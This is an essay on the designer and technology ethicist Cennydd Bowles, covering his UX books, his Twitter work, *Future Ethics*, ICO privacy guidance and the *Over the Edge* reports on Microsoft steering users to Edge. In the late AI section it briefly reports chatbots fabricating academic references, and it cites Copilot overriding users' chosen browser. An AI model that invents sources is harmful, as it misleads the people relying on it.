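# Cennydd Bowles: designer, technology ethicist and author of Future Ethics

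## User experience design and Twitter, to 2015

Cennydd Bowles is a Welsh designer and technology ethicist who wrote *Future Ethics* (2018) and was a design manager at Twitter in London. He spent more than a decade making digital products before he began criticising them, and has since trained teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM in the ethics of new technology, according to All Tech Is Human's interview series *Changemakers*. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving the technology industry to study deception and morality in AI.

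Bowles's first profession was user experience (UX) design, which uses research, prototypes and testing to design products around their users' needs. For example, a UX designer working on a website that sells train tickets might watch people try to buy one, notice that many of them cannot tell which fare allows a later train home, sketch a page that explains the difference, and then watch other people use the sketch. Interaction design is a closely related craft that deals with how a person and a digital product respond to each other, such as what the screen does when a traveller picks a date with no seats left and how easily she can go back.

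Bowles distinguished UX from user-centred design, though designers often treat the terms as synonyms. In *Looking Beyond User-Centered Design*, a column for the web design magazine A List Apart, he wrote that UX is the discipline and user-centred design is one process for practising it, in which designers study users, sketch ideas, prototype the promising ones, test and repeat. The field was young when he entered it. In a later essay for Readymag, a maker of web design software, Bowles recalled that early digital design tended towards one of two extremes, either baffling experiments in Flash animation or page layout that developers did in passing. The UX movement took shape only in the early 2000s.

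### From physics to Clearleft

Bowles took a physics degree and then a master's in IT, where he became interested in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In Creative Bloq's *Cennydd Bowles on designing for Twitter*, he said he had arrived with a young programmer's confidence that anyone could design a form, then discovered that the form was the complex part. Britain had little interaction design work then, so he worked it into other jobs. He spent five years in government, nominally as a "web person", and suspected that nobody else in Nottingham was doing what he did. In 2007 he took a lead interface post at the price comparison site uSwitch, where he tried to win colleagues over to user-centred thinking "by doing it".

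He then joined Clearleft, a design agency whose clients, including Samsung, the Open University and Gumtree, already saw design as an investment. He also worked on UX London, the agency's conference, though accounts of his role differ. UIE, a design training company, and The IA Conference describe him as a co-founder in their biographies of him, while Clearleft, on the UX London (2016) site, calls him an alumnus who "once helped us put together" the schedule.

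### Design without permission

Bowles drew on his years before Clearleft for his first book, written with his Clearleft colleague James Box. *Undercover User Experience Design* (2010) addressed people who had learned UX methods but worked for organisations that did not care about them. Box had once built a UX service from nothing at an agency with no interest in it, and Bowles had worked in places where senior managers and product owners controlled the website. They advised readers to start anyway, on a small scale, and use the results to make the case for UX.

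The two explained to the web magazine UX Booth that an "undercover" designer works as a facilitator, not in secret. A designer in an unsympathetic company, they said, has neither the spare time nor the authority to change things alone, and so must gather allies and get colleagues interested before anyone has to approve a budget. They included a method in the book only if it was quick, cheap and realistic. They said detailed research was often worth having, but most readers would rarely get the chance to do it, and a shortcut that got them most of the way would avoid awkward conversations about money and authority.

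Within that limit, the book follows the ordinary course of a design project. The reader first explores the problem, then generates ideas. Bowles and Box warn against falling for the first one. However exciting it feels, they write in the chapter *Generating Ideas*, "it won't be your best." In *Making It Real* they tell the reader to choose ideas that meet the needs of the business as well as those of users, and to give them a concrete form while there is still room to change them. Testing and refinement follow, then a chapter on working with other people. Bowles and Box thought designers had neglected working with others, especially critique, which means showing unfinished work to colleagues, asking for objections and dealing with them, so that everyone agrees on a design before anybody builds it.

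Guerrilla usability testing is the approach at its most practical. UX Booth (2013) quoted the designer Martin Belam, who called it "the art of pouncing on lone people in cafes and public spaces" and filming them for a couple of minutes as they use a website. For example, a developer at an online shop might suspect that customers cannot find the delivery charge. In her lunch break, she could take a laptop to a café, ask a stranger to work out the total cost of a pair of shoes, and record the screen. After a few repeats, she might have footage of people getting stuck in the same place, which she could show to a manager who would never have paid for a study. Bowles and Box thought a motivated designer or developer had little more than a lunch break to lose.

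At Clearleft they also often ran usability tests at the start of work with a new client to see how the client reacted. A company that took the findings seriously needed a different design strategy from one that dismissed them. In their experience, start-ups usually believed in usability testing but didn't do any, sometimes to move faster and often because nobody was in charge of it.

About three-quarters of the roughly 500 ratings on Goodreads give the book four or five stars, and one reviewer there used it as the main text for a course. A recurring criticism is that the book tries to cover too much. Alexander Debkaliuk, who liked it, wanted more examples of actual undercover work and a title that matched the contents. A reader named Grant thought it padded a good, simple idea with basics that other books treat better. The chapter list from the publisher, Peachpit, partly supports these criticisms,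 since four of the seven chapters cover the standard stages of a project. But a lone designer with no budget and no trained colleagues needs the basics, and may get only one cheap book to learn them from.

The method itself has a more serious limit. A couple of minutes in a café can show that a stranger fails to find the delivery charge, but people sitting alone in a café are a skewed sample of almost any company's customers. Such tests also don't address whether the company should be selling the product, or selling it that way. Undercover designers get a good deal done by avoiding conversations about authority, but they leave that authority unchanged. The approach is reasonable for fixing a confusing form, but poorly suited to problems that stem from something management wants.

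### The book he gave up

Bowles left Clearleft after three years, feeling that he was coasting, and became self-employed. He had begun a second book, *Designing the Wider Web*, which was due "this summer" according to UIE's biography of him but was never published. Around 2011, responsive design, in which a page rearranges itself to fit the screen, was becoming normal practice, and the range of phones, tablets and other devices was growing fast. Bowles was attempting something close to a "grand unified theory" of designing for all of them. Although he wrote quickly, the field changed faster than he could cover it, and at 25,000 words he thought he was further from finishing than when he started. When he announced his next job in 2012, he still planned to continue the book.

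### Twitter and TweetDeck

Bowles joined Twitter in May 2012 as its first designer outside the United States. The company then had about 30 designers, nearly all in San Francisco. In *Joining Twitter*, he explained the move by saying that Twitter was shaping global culture and was a company that "appreciates the ethical implications of its work".

His first large project was TweetDeck, an application that shows many streams of tweets side by side in columns, for people who need to watch Twitter all day. Four months after joining, he introduced version 2.0 in Twitter's *Designing new TweetDeck*. The changes were mostly visual, and each addressed a specific problem. People with many columns lost their place, so the designers numbered the columns and put clear gutters between them. Long hours at the screen tired the eyes, so the new version let users choose a light theme and set the type size,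 and the team checked each of the dozen combinations for legibility. The team spent weeks on the redesign, reviewing the whole application, drawing dozens of sketches, making detailed mock-ups in Photoshop, and finally building a working prototype in the browser, where the designers could adjust the last details.

The London design team grew to six, including a specialist in motion and prototyping. Bowles worked with the specialist to try to set standards for animation across Twitter, covering what should move, when, how and why. Motion can show a user where something has gone or whether a tap has registered, and he also wanted people to recognise a movement as Twitter's own. Towards the end of his time there, he worked on a project for people in emerging markets who could not afford to download the full Android application and use 50 megabytes of data in a day.

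He also led the design of TweetDeck 3.0, which he codenamed "Evo", for evolution. He called the choice "essentially political". Earlier redesigns had hurt the team, with scrapped code and a scramble for deadlines, and he meant the name to reassure colleagues that this one would build on what they had. Journalists were TweetDeck's core audience, so he spent time in the BBC and Guardian newsrooms to find out what they wanted from Twitter.

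Bowles favoured gradual change because people who use a tool every day have learned where things are, and a bold redesign makes them learn again. He thought users needed to understand what was changing, why, and how they would benefit. If designers go too far too quickly, he told Creative Bloq, "you lose them", or at the very least they lose the product they loved. He gave no figures for how users responded to the new version, so his argument rests on experience and good sense. It is persuasive for a professional tool. It also suits the product's owner, who has other reasons to leave users' habits alone. Creative Bloq's writer listed among the redesign's aims that it should "encourage users to linger", but the article did not cover whether journalists benefit from spending longer in TweetDeck.

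### The A List Apart columns

While he worked at Twitter, Bowles wrote a series of columns for A List Apart. In *Looking Beyond User-Centered Design*, from early 2013, he criticised his profession's favourite process. He argued that user-centred design had improved an early web built by designers who pleased only themselves, but that it was slow and some of the research was wasted. He thought research was worthwhile only if it was unbiased, dealt with something central to the product, produced a new insight and led to new ideas. In his view, it met all these conditions less often than its advocates claimed. In many cases, he argued, an experienced designer would do better in the same time by skipping the research, relying on judgement and then improving the result in stages. He also disliked the process's scientific pretensions and the idea that good design should be invisible, because that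 would leave no room for style.

Other designers disagreed. 90 Percent of Everything's *Is user centered design broken or is it just us* (2013) argued that many of Bowles's individual points were right but his overall thesis was wrong. It retold a joke about programmers who adjust the rules of baseball until they are playing with rolled-up socks and barely moving, and suggested that designers might likewise be finding fault with a process they had never properly followed. In *Explaining Water to Fish*, Karen McGrane accepted that the method had limits and that other processes could be equally valid in the right circumstances, but she was plainly tired of hearing that it was not good enough. A commenter on the original column pointed out that the method grew out of military aviation in the Second World War, where a designer's untested hunch could kill someone.

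The exchange leaves Bowles with a narrower claim than his headline suggested, that judgement can replace research when designers know their users' world well and mistakes are easy to fix. His own practice is consistent with this, since he visited newsrooms when he needed to know how journalists worked.

In that column, Bowles complained that user-centred design could turn inexperienced designers against business priorities, and called it "infantile" to defend this as a counterweight to colleagues who put business first. This fits awkwardly with his later column *On Changing the World*, in which he asked for much more resistance.

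Bowles began with the boast in the title, which he thought easy to mock but hard to deny. He argued that technology was unsettling law, finance, education, defence and politics, and that the people responsible were a small group, mostly young, white and male, clustered in a few rich cities. He counted himself among them. He said they had no special insight into the cultural effects of their work ("frankly, we're pretty clueless there"), but they could see the next wave of technology coming. He cited the researcher Bill Buxton's estimate that a new technology takes about 20 years to reach the mainstream. Bowles thought this early warning gave insiders a duty to explain the technology to the public and listen to the response while there was still time to change course. He suggested discussing 3D printing, voice input, pervasive networks and embedded computing before the products reached the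 shops.

Bowles thought products could do some of the explaining themselves, an idea he called self-disclosure. A voice-operated device could tell its owner how to stop other people from triggering it. A car that transmits driving data could show who receives the data, and why sharing it with an insurer might lower the premium. The idea went against the fashion for seamless devices that hide their workings. Bowles objected that when such a device fails, its owner cannot find out why. The owner also has to trust it with no means of judging whether it deserves trust, which makes it easy to hide hostile behaviour, such as passing personal data to an unknown address or dialling a premium-rate number. He thought new kinds of technology should explain themselves at first, and designers could gradually reduce the explanations as the public grew used to them.

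Bowles advised people in the industry to expose dark patterns and teach the public to avoid them. Dark patterns are interface tricks that mislead or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. He said an employer who applied unethical pressure deserved a "hearty middle-fingered farewell".

The first commenter under the column rightly noted that it left out revenue. Companies know that openness can put customers off, and doing the right thing is harder when it loses them money. Another reader replied that if improving lives means being less rich, so be it. That is a respectable moral position, but it gives companies no reason to adopt it. Bowles's own answer was that an informed public would trust the industry more and want more of its products. He offered no evidence for this, and it does not address a firm that profits because its customers do not understand what it is doing.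 His advice to resign is also weak, because he justified it by the strong job market, which may not last, and because resigning leaves fewer people inside the company to object. He did not apply any of this to Twitter.

The column shows that Bowles was publishing his moral concerns while he still worked at Twitter, and that he then understood them largely as a matter of candour and individual courage. *Letter to a Junior Designer* reflects the same outlook. In it he advised a younger colleague to distrust first ideas, to have a reason for the position of every pixel, and to show the evidence for a belief instead of its intensity. He also remarked in passing that, as a designer grows more senior, "your attention may turn from tools and techniques to values and ethics." On his site Stuff & Nonsense, fellow designer Andy Clarke called the letter's tone "profoundly negative" and published a more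 encouraging letter of his own. Bowles told All Tech Is Human that he left Twitter in 2015, after a final year in which the company's failures over abuse had shaken his faith in the industry.

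## Future Ethics and the turn to design ethics, 2015–2018

Bowles had not decided what to do next when he left Twitter. Soon afterwards, Creative Bloq announced that he would speak at a conference about sound and motion in digital products. Its interviewer mentioned his strong views on design ethics only in passing.

He later traced his change of direction to his last year at Twitter. When he joined in 2012, he told All Tech Is Human, people credited technology with the triumph of the Arab Spring, and "technoutopianism was the default perspective". He came to think that social media had uprooted some hierarchies, but that the powerful and the malicious had learned to exploit the chaos that followed. Gamergate, a trolling campaign against women in the games industry, followed in 2014 and 2015, largely on Twitter. It struck him that Twitter and the industry at large "were failing in our responsibilities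 toward vulnerable users".

By early 2017 he had spent many months on research and was speaking about it at Interaction 17, a design conference in New York. In *Ethics in the AI Age*, Bowles (2017) argued that connected products would soon require far more public trust, and that companies were wasting it on "racist chatbots, manipulative research, privacy violations". He blamed a mistaken belief that technology is neutral. His conference biography announced a book, *Ethical by Design*, due that year. In his slides for the talk, he included one of the tests he would later teach and recommended Plato, Kant and Mill alongside books on design.

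Bowles published *Future Ethics* in September 2018 through his own NowNext Press. Alan Cooper, the software designer who popularised personas (invented characters who stand for typical users), wrote the foreword. Bowles wrote the book for designers, product managers and software engineers, and set out to turn ethical theory into advice they could use at work.

### Three lenses, one checkbox

Bowles based the book on three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences, and favours whatever produces the most happiness and least suffering overall. Deontology judges it by duties, which hold even when breaking them would be beneficial. Virtue ethics judges it by what it shows about the character of the person who does it. Bowles introduced deontology in the chapter on persuasion, utilitarianism in the one on data, and virtue ethics in the one on machines that see and listen.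 In a passage that the web designer Brad Frost quoted in his review of the book, Bowles called the theories lenses rather than tools, and wrote that a designer cannot "simply crank the handle and see what results".

For teams that want something to use in a meeting, he boiled the theories down to four questions. He set them out in a conference talk, *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles at SustainableUX* (2019):

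- What if everyone did what I'm about to do? (deontology)
- Am I treating people as ends or as means? (deontology)
- Am I maximising happiness for the greatest number of people? (utilitarianism)
- Would I be happy for this to be a front-page story? (virtue ethics)

His example was a subscription product whose manager wants automatic renewal switched on by default. Bowles applied only the first question to it. If everyone shipped every deceptive interface they could think of, people would trust their devices far less and use them less, so the designer has grounds to refuse. This is a loose reading of Kant, who asked whether the principle behind an action could work at all if everybody followed it. Deception fails Kant's test because it depends on trust that universal deception would destroy. Bowles asked whether the resulting world would be better or worse, which comes close to judging the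 action by its consequences.

The answer also depends on his premise that the default is deceptive. If the company hides the setting and hopes people forget, the default fails the second question too, because the company is using forgetful customers purely as income. If the company states the default plainly and sends a reminder a week before charging, customers can decide for themselves, and neither duty-based question gives a strong reason to object.

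A utilitarian would need to know how many people automatic renewal helps or harms, and by how much. If 10,000 subscribers each pay £60 a year, and 9,000 want to continue while 1,000 have forgotten that they signed up, automatic renewal saves the 9,000 a small chore and takes £60,000 a year from the rest for something they don't use. For a photo-editing app, the harm seems to outweigh the benefit. For car insurance, the benefit may be greater, since a lapse could leave a driver without cover. A utilitarian might accept even a poorly signposted default if lapses did enough damage. A deontologist would still object to the concealment, though both would prefer the version with the reminder.

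The front-page question works against a company that counts on its customers forgetting to cancel. It works less well against ordinary automatic renewal, which is too common for a newspaper to report. Bowles saw a related problem, that fear of embarrassment is a shaky basis for moral action.

The lenses can also conflict. Bowles offered the designer Paul Robert Lloyd a free copy of the book, either digital or a paperback printed and shipped by Amazon, which Lloyd boycotts. In *Future Ethics by Cennydd Bowles*, Lloyd applied the lenses to the choice. Thinking about consequences, he leaned towards the paperback, because he was more likely to read it. Asking what would happen if everyone ordered through Amazon pointed him to the digital copy. He was willing to admit publicly to choosing the paperback, so he thought it passed the virtue test. The lenses gave him better reasons for each option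 but no way to rank them, and Bowles's four questions don't provide one either. Bowles is not neutral between the lenses. He later wrote on his blog that he disagrees with utilitarianism's main assumptions and that his audiences tend to notice.

### Unintended consequences

Bowles began by asking whether technology is neutral. In passages quoted in UXPA Magazine's *How to Build A Better Future (Book Review)*, he contrasted instrumentalists, who think a technology is just a tool that people use well or badly, with determinists, who think it shapes society whatever people intend. He accused technologists of switching between the two views as it suited them: "technology will change the world, but if the world changes, don't blame us." He preferred the mediation theory of the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, in which people and technologies shape the world together. On this view, a gunman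 is a combination of man and gun that can do what neither could do alone.

In the SustainableUX talk he supported the point with the low bridges on the parkways to Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Sociologists have since disputed the story, partly because the parkways barred buses anyway. Bowles told it as settled fact. His argument can hold without it, since a low bridge excludes bus passengers whatever its builder intended.

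Bowles illustrated unintended consequences with a story, possibly a legend, from colonial India, where the British offered a bounty for dead cobras. People started breeding cobras to collect it. When the authorities noticed and cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Anyone who had asked how a poor but enterprising person would respond to the bounty could have predicted this. As Bowles put it, "unintended does not mean unforeseeable". He called the industry's failure to look ahead negligence.

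Bowles used Airbnb to show how designers overlook people who don't use their product. Airbnb is a good service by the standards of user-centred design because it works well for hosts and guests, but their neighbours get new strangers every few days, suitcases on the cobbles at 4am and higher rents. He wanted teams to count everyone a product can affect as a stakeholder, not only those who can affect the product. This is a more serious criticism of user-centred design than the one he had made in A List Apart, where he complained mainly that it was slow and wasted research.

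Several of his methods are ways of bringing missing people into the room:

- A *persona non grata* is a full persona for a harasser, troll or hacker, with goals and motives, which the team then tries to frustrate.
- A *designated dissenter*, an idea he took from Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher's *Design for Real Life*, challenges the team's assumptions, for example by playing someone in a messy divorce who meets a form asking for marital status. Teams should rotate the job, or they will learn to work around whoever has it.
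- The *veil of ignorance*, from the philosopher John Rawls, asks people to design a system as if they did not know their own place in it. A designer at Airbnb would have to imagine that she might turn out to be the neighbour.

His most distinctive method is the "provocatype", an object built to start an argument rather than to be sold. His example was a charging station for electric cars by the Dutch designers Marcel Schouwenaar and Harm van Beek, set in a future where electricity is scarce. It stood about two metres high, with cables, coloured lights and a display of who would get power and when. Drivers identified themselves with cards, which the designers also made. A doctor's card gave top priority and warned that misuse was punishable, while the card for someone on probation gave low priority and a cap. Most people would agree with a proposal for "allocating energy fairly by algorithm",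 but agreeing is harder while holding the probation card. A provocatype can only expose the futures its makers think of, and Bowles offered no evidence on how often any of these methods had changed a product.

### Bias, persuasion and surveillance

The chapter headings on algorithmic bias in *Future Ethics* cover the sources of bias, defining fairness and reducing harm. Bowles explained the problem of defining fairness in a later essay for ethical.net, *Artificial intelligence: who owns the future?* A system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend learns from past arrests and sentences, so it also learns the prejudices of the police and courts. He cited COMPAS, a risk-scoring system used across the United States. ProPublica journalists had accused it of bias against Black defendants, though Bowles noted that the finding was still contested.

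Part of the dispute is about what "fair" means. For example, a system might assess two groups of 100 defendants, of whom 50 reoffend in the first and 20 in the second. If it labels 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group reoffend, it treats the groups alike by that measure. But it also wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, and only 8 of the 80 in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, removing one inequality generally creates another. Bowles concluded that people have to choose which biases to remove and which to accept, and that computers are poorly suited to making the choice.

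He worried about what persuasion does to designers as well as users. At SustainableUX, he said that in data-driven companies users gradually become experimental subjects and then a way to hit targets, until "people become masses". His remedy was sometimes to make products harder to use. He imagined a free, ad-funded home hub that asks for sensitive data such as the owner's location or biometrics. The owner would have to write "I agree" on the screen by hand instead of pressing a button, so that she stopped to consider the risk.

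The same imaginary hub would show which data was going to advertisers and let her withdraw any of it. Bowles modelled this on the energy display in the Toyota Prius, which shows drivers how their acceleration and braking affect the flow of power, so they can learn to use less. The idea develops the "self-disclosure" he had proposed in A List Apart. It is a good idea, but the comparison with the Prius is generous, because Toyota loses nothing when a driver uses the display to save money. An advertising business loses income each time a user withdraws data, so it has a reason to make the display dull or the handwriting optional.

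Surveillance takes up much of two chapters, which include sections on encryption and on surveillance systems that their owners can later repurpose. "Data that is harmless today may make you traceable tomorrow," Bowles wrote. In an example from the ethical.net essay, someone could run old CCTV footage through facial recognition to reconstruct where a person had been and with whom. Removing names offers little protection, since the researcher Latanya Sweeney found that she could identify more than half of the US population from gender, date of birth and town.

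### War and work

The chapter on surveillance also covers autonomous war. Its title, "You Have Twenty Seconds To Comply", quotes an armed robot in the film *RoboCop*, and it ends with sections on moral disobedience and its consequences. Bowles said he feared that autonomous weapons could put "death-dealing power in the hands of tiny groups". An army normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order, and machines would remove that check. In the essay, he still left open whether a human should always make life-and-death decisions.

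He also warned at SustainableUX that automation could "ravage the world of work" and deepen inequality. The book's eighth chapter, "No Cash, No Jobs, No Hope?", opens with the central question in that debate, which is whether automation will be different this time. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs but people found others, so a pessimist has to explain why that would not happen again. The chapter then covers inequality, the ethics of capitalism and the search for meaning, which suggests that Bowles saw the loss of work as more than a loss of wages.

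### How machines should treat us

The second half of that chapter is about the machines themselves. It has sections on consciousness, whether a machine could count as a person, the danger of seeing human qualities in machines, how people ought to treat machines, and how machines ought to treat people. The chapter, which opens with jobs, ends with a section on AI that surpasses humans, called "Superintelligence and doomsdays". It isn't clear from the headings how likely or how dangerous Bowles thought such AI was.

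He discussed the two questions about treatment in later essays for ethical.net. In *Should we be polite to chatbots?*, from early 2023, he wrote that chatbots were not sentient and did not understand language as people do, so rudeness could not hurt them. He still favoured politeness because, adapting Kant's remarks on cruelty to animals, he thought people who grow used to being harsh may become harsher with each other. He added that people would probably never know for sure whether a machine was sentient, and might miss the evidence if they waited for it to behave like an animal or a human.

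In *Teaching machines right from wrong*, Bowles considered how to make AI behave ethically. He rejected fixed rules because they cannot cover every case. A robot forbidden to harm humans could not perform surgery, or break someone's arm to pull them from a burning car. Broad principles are also difficult because ethicists disagree about which to choose, and an AI that learns from human behaviour would learn from people who cheat and lie. Ideally, he thought, developers would raise an AI like a child, letting it practise on small decisions and giving it more freedom as it earned trust. He expected commercial pressure to lead companies to use AI for serious decisions long before that, relying on a mix of guiding principles, human examples and trial and error. He concluded that an advanced AI without moral guardrails "could be profoundly dangerous".

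*Artificial intelligence: who owns the future?* is the broadest of these essays. The ethical.net author archive lists it under Bowles's name. It dates from the spring of 2023, because it refers to "the late Gordon Moore", who died that March, and Frost linked to it on 19 June. ChatGPT had been released since the book came out nearly five years earlier, and Bowles now objected to the word "hallucinating" for what he called fabrication, as when a chatbot invents academic references that no librarian could find. He held that AI companies had chosen, "whether consciously or not", to put plausibility ahead of accuracy.

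Bowles told All Tech Is Human in an interview that nobody should use a system for sentencing or hiring if nobody can explain its decisions. He was more cautious in the essay, where he wrote only that there was "a fair case" for keeping such systems away from lives and livelihoods.

Bowles gave superintelligence one sentence, asking whether AIs smarter than people, if people ever create them, will value what people value, "not least human life itself". He offered no answer or probability. He took the risk seriously enough to want a democratic debate about it, and objected that a tiny cluster of AI firms was making the decisions.

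### Reception

Reviewers in the design world liked *Future Ethics*. Audrey Bryson, in UXPA Magazine, thought Bowles had revived old ethical arguments in a "provocative and terrifying light" and recommended it as a reference on methods and case studies. Frost wanted a few million copies "crop-dusted over Silicon Valley", a line Bowles used on the book's page. Lloyd called the book valuable and necessary, but warned that it might leave readers despondent and that the theories often raise more questions than they answer. He also disclosed that he had known Bowles for years and had read early drafts.

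All three reviewers work in or near Bowles's field and judged the book by its usefulness to people like themselves. Their praise is therefore better evidence that designers found it readable and motivating than that its philosophy is sound.

A Spanish edition, *La Ética del Futuro*, was on sale by early 2024. Silvia Calvet and Gaby Prado translated it, and Ariel Guersenzvaig wrote a second foreword to accompany Cooper's. Bowles said he had long wanted a Spanish edition because the effects of new technology are not just the domain of "Silicon Valley or London technologists".

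### The problem of corporate power

The strongest objection to the book is that Bowles asks the wrong people to change. A designer who applies the four questions to the automatic renewal and decides against it still has a manager with a revenue target, who can give the work to somebody else if she refuses. The company may even benefit from her efforts, since it can point to its ethics workshops while selling the same thing. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff makes this kind of objection to technology ethics in general, not to Bowles in particular.

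The persona non grata, the dissenter and the provocatype, all of which Bowles recommended, depend on a company being willing to act on what they reveal. He told All Tech Is Human that whichever company is closest to the user should take responsibility for the whole service, including what its partners do with customers' data. That is a sensible rule for stopping firms from blaming each other, but it leaves open who would enforce it.

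Bowles was aware of the problem. *Future Ethics* has sections on the ethics of capitalism and on whether some of the book's questions are really political, and in it he warns against resting the case for ethics on profit. At SustainableUX he gave a more direct answer, collective action. Technology workers can stop production, he said ("lift your hands off the keyboard and not a whole lot gets built"), and although they may be weak individually, they are expensive and hard to replace.

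He pointed to two recent cases at Google. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. Later that year thousands walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Maven is the better example for his purposes, because the staff changed what the company was willing to build. Google promised after the Maven protests not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

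This answer is much better than his earlier advice to resign, since it keeps objectors inside the company and gives them some leverage. But it has the same weakness, because it also relies on a shortage of skilled workers. The summary of Bowles's 2024 appearance on Larry Swanson's podcast *Content and AI* described employees' power over ethical decisions as "diminished recently". Bowles conceded in the SustainableUX talk that not everyone can safely take the personal risks he was recommending.

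His other answer was regulation, which he wanted technologists to help shape. He said no one "wants bad regulation", but that is too trusting, because a company may well want a weak rule, or one that only its smaller competitors will struggle to meet. By the time of the ethical.net essay, he no longer thought technologists could manage this alone. "What we really need now is outside help," he wrote, urging the public to ask how their schools, employers, police and armed forces were using AI, and to make those in power justify their decisions.

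## NowNext, public bodies and teaching, 2018–2025

After *Future Ethics*, Bowles made much of his living by helping organisations act on advice like the book's. He traded as NowNext, a studio for responsible design and futures work, the structured study of possible futures to prepare for change rather than predict it. Several conference biographies call him its managing director, though the business was small. Endole's *Nownext Ltd*, a summary of company records, lists one employee and one director. The company dates from February 2012, three months before he joined Twitter, so it predates his work on ethics. It was still active in January 2026, and he signed a report under its name that May.

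In *2025 / client vacancies*, Bowles offered to train teams in the basics of technology ethics, review prototypes, help start responsible AI programmes, or give a talk and then advise key people individually. He expected clients to ask first what could go wrong with their product and how they might prevent it. In June 2022 he had taught a workshop called "What could go wrong?", which UX London advertised as including techniques from strategic foresight, practical ethics and science fiction. Soon afterwards he worked at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on a detailed written procedure for one kind of harm, the misuse of personal data.

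### The Information Commissioner's Office

By September 2022, Bowles was a principal technology adviser at the ICO, which enforces data protection law in the UK. A podcast listing from that month, Amazon Music's *Cennydd Bowles (Twitter, ClearLeft, ICO) on ethics in design* (2022), gives him that title. He had returned to self-employment by about March 2023.

The law requires companies to consider privacy throughout a product's development and to be able to prove that they did. In *Privacy in the product design lifecycle*, Bowles said he had written guidance on this duty with many ICO colleagues, and addressed it directly to designers, product managers and engineers. He warned them that they could not leave the legal team to make excuses later, and mentioned Meta's €265 million fine. The ICO published the guidance in March (ICO, 2023).

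The guidance covers six stages, which RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on privacy in the product design lifecycle* lists as kick-off, research, design, development, launch and post-launch. For example, a team building a running app that shows friends each other's routes might use it like this:

1. At kick-off, the team introduces the project to colleagues who know data protection law. It also settles its lawful basis for using the data, such as the runner's consent, which Reed Smith's *Takeaways from ICO's 'Privacy in the product design lifecycle' guidance* describes as the first step.
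2. Designers sketch versions of the app that process no personal information. The ICO suggests "crazy eights", an exercise in which each person draws eight ideas in eight minutes. One sketch might keep every route on the runner's own phone.
3. The designers fill their mock-ups with invented runners instead of real users' data.
4. At a critique session, colleagues ask what-if questions, using the ICO's list of data protection harms as a prompt. What if most routes start at the runner's front door? What if a violent former partner is still on her list of friends?
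5. The lead designer refuses to sign off the design until the team shows how it has dealt with these questions, perhaps by hiding the first and last 300 metres of every route.

Most of this fits into meetings that designers already hold, so a small company can do it without an ethics department. The last step also gives someone the power to stop a bad design, which the designated dissenter in *Future Ethics* did not have. But the guidance separates what companies must, should and could do, and the what-if questions and the refusal to sign off are both in the "could" category, so a manager in a hurry can skip them. The method also depends on someone in the room thinking of the former partner. The ICO's list makes that more likely for privacy, but a team worried that its app encourages compulsive exercise would need a different list and would have a weaker legal argument if management objected.

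Later in 2023 the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a joint paper on harmful design. They objected to five patterns, including confirmshaming (making people feel guilty for declining an offer) and bundling several consents into one. Bowles had little involvement in the paper and no longer worked at the ICO, so he could say publicly what he thought it meant. In *Taking aim*, he called it "a warning shot" and expected legal action or outright bans fairly soon. He was right that regulators would get tougher. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court first.

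### Over the Edge

For his next large project, Bowles worked with Harry Brignull, the researcher who coined the term "dark patterns". *Over the Edge*, published in January 2024, examined how Microsoft steers Windows users towards its own browser, Edge. Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, paid for the study, and the two men disclosed this. The project eventually produced some evidence on whether regulation changes design.

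According to Elon University's *New research by Fulbright Visiting Scholar Cennydd Bowles examines harmful design*, Brignull searched Microsoft's interfaces and logged what he found, then Bowles assessed the possible harms, explained what was deceptive, coercive or manipulative about the designs, and recommended changes. They judged the designs against a list of 16 known patterns. "Obstruction", for example, means making it harder for users to do what they are trying to do, and "preselection" means choosing an option for them in advance.

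Bowles thought Microsoft's worst practice was inserting a message into Google's download page for Chrome to discourage people from downloading the browser. He called this interference with a competitor's website "ethically indefensible". Mozilla said in its announcement, *Over the Edge*, that Microsoft had recently promised to stop only a few of the tactics in the report, and only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Microsoft had not replied to the report when TechRadar published *Mozilla blows the whistle on Microsoft*.

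Two years later Brignull and Bowles (2026), in *Over the Edge 2.0*, repeated the exercise on Windows 10 and 11 in the United States, India, the UK and Germany, which stood for the EEA. They asked whether users could download another browser, make it the default and carry on using it without harmful interference. In their opinion the answer was no to all three, in every country. Mozilla's *Over the Edge 2.0* (2026), a summary of the findings, picked out two newer practices:

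- Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, opens links in Edge whatever default the user has chosen.
- When the researchers backed up a Windows 10 computer that used another browser and restored it to a new Windows 11 machine, the browser did not transfer and Edge silently became the default.

The first plainly overrides the user's choice. The second is less clear-cut, since a computer can't default to a browser that isn't installed on it. Microsoft could still have told the user what had happened and offered to install the old browser, especially as it markets the tool as a seamless way to move.

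The researchers found fewer harmful patterns in Germany than elsewhere and attributed this to regulatory pressure. That inference is reasonable, because Microsoft dropped several tactics where the EU's Digital Markets Act applies and kept them elsewhere. Some of the tactics survived in Germany too, but users there got a fairer choice without Microsoft's designers having to become more ethical, which supports Bowles's move towards regulation.

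Brignull and Bowles also argued that such designs are wrong even when nobody can demonstrate harm, because they all rely on deception, coercion or manipulation. By their definitions, a design deceives by giving the user a false belief. It coerces by keeping her from a reasonable option that would be in her interests, leaving her worse off. It manipulates by bypassing her reasoning, or by making refusal so tiresome that she gives in.

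These definitions are broad enough to count a misleading screen as deception even if nobody meant to mislead, so the researchers don't have to prove what Microsoft intended. The last form of manipulation might also cover the handwritten "I agree" on Bowles's imaginary home hub, because it and Microsoft's design both discourage a choice by making it take more effort. Bowles could reply that the handwriting protects the owner while Microsoft's obstacles protect Microsoft, but then the definition needs to include whose interests the extra effort serves.

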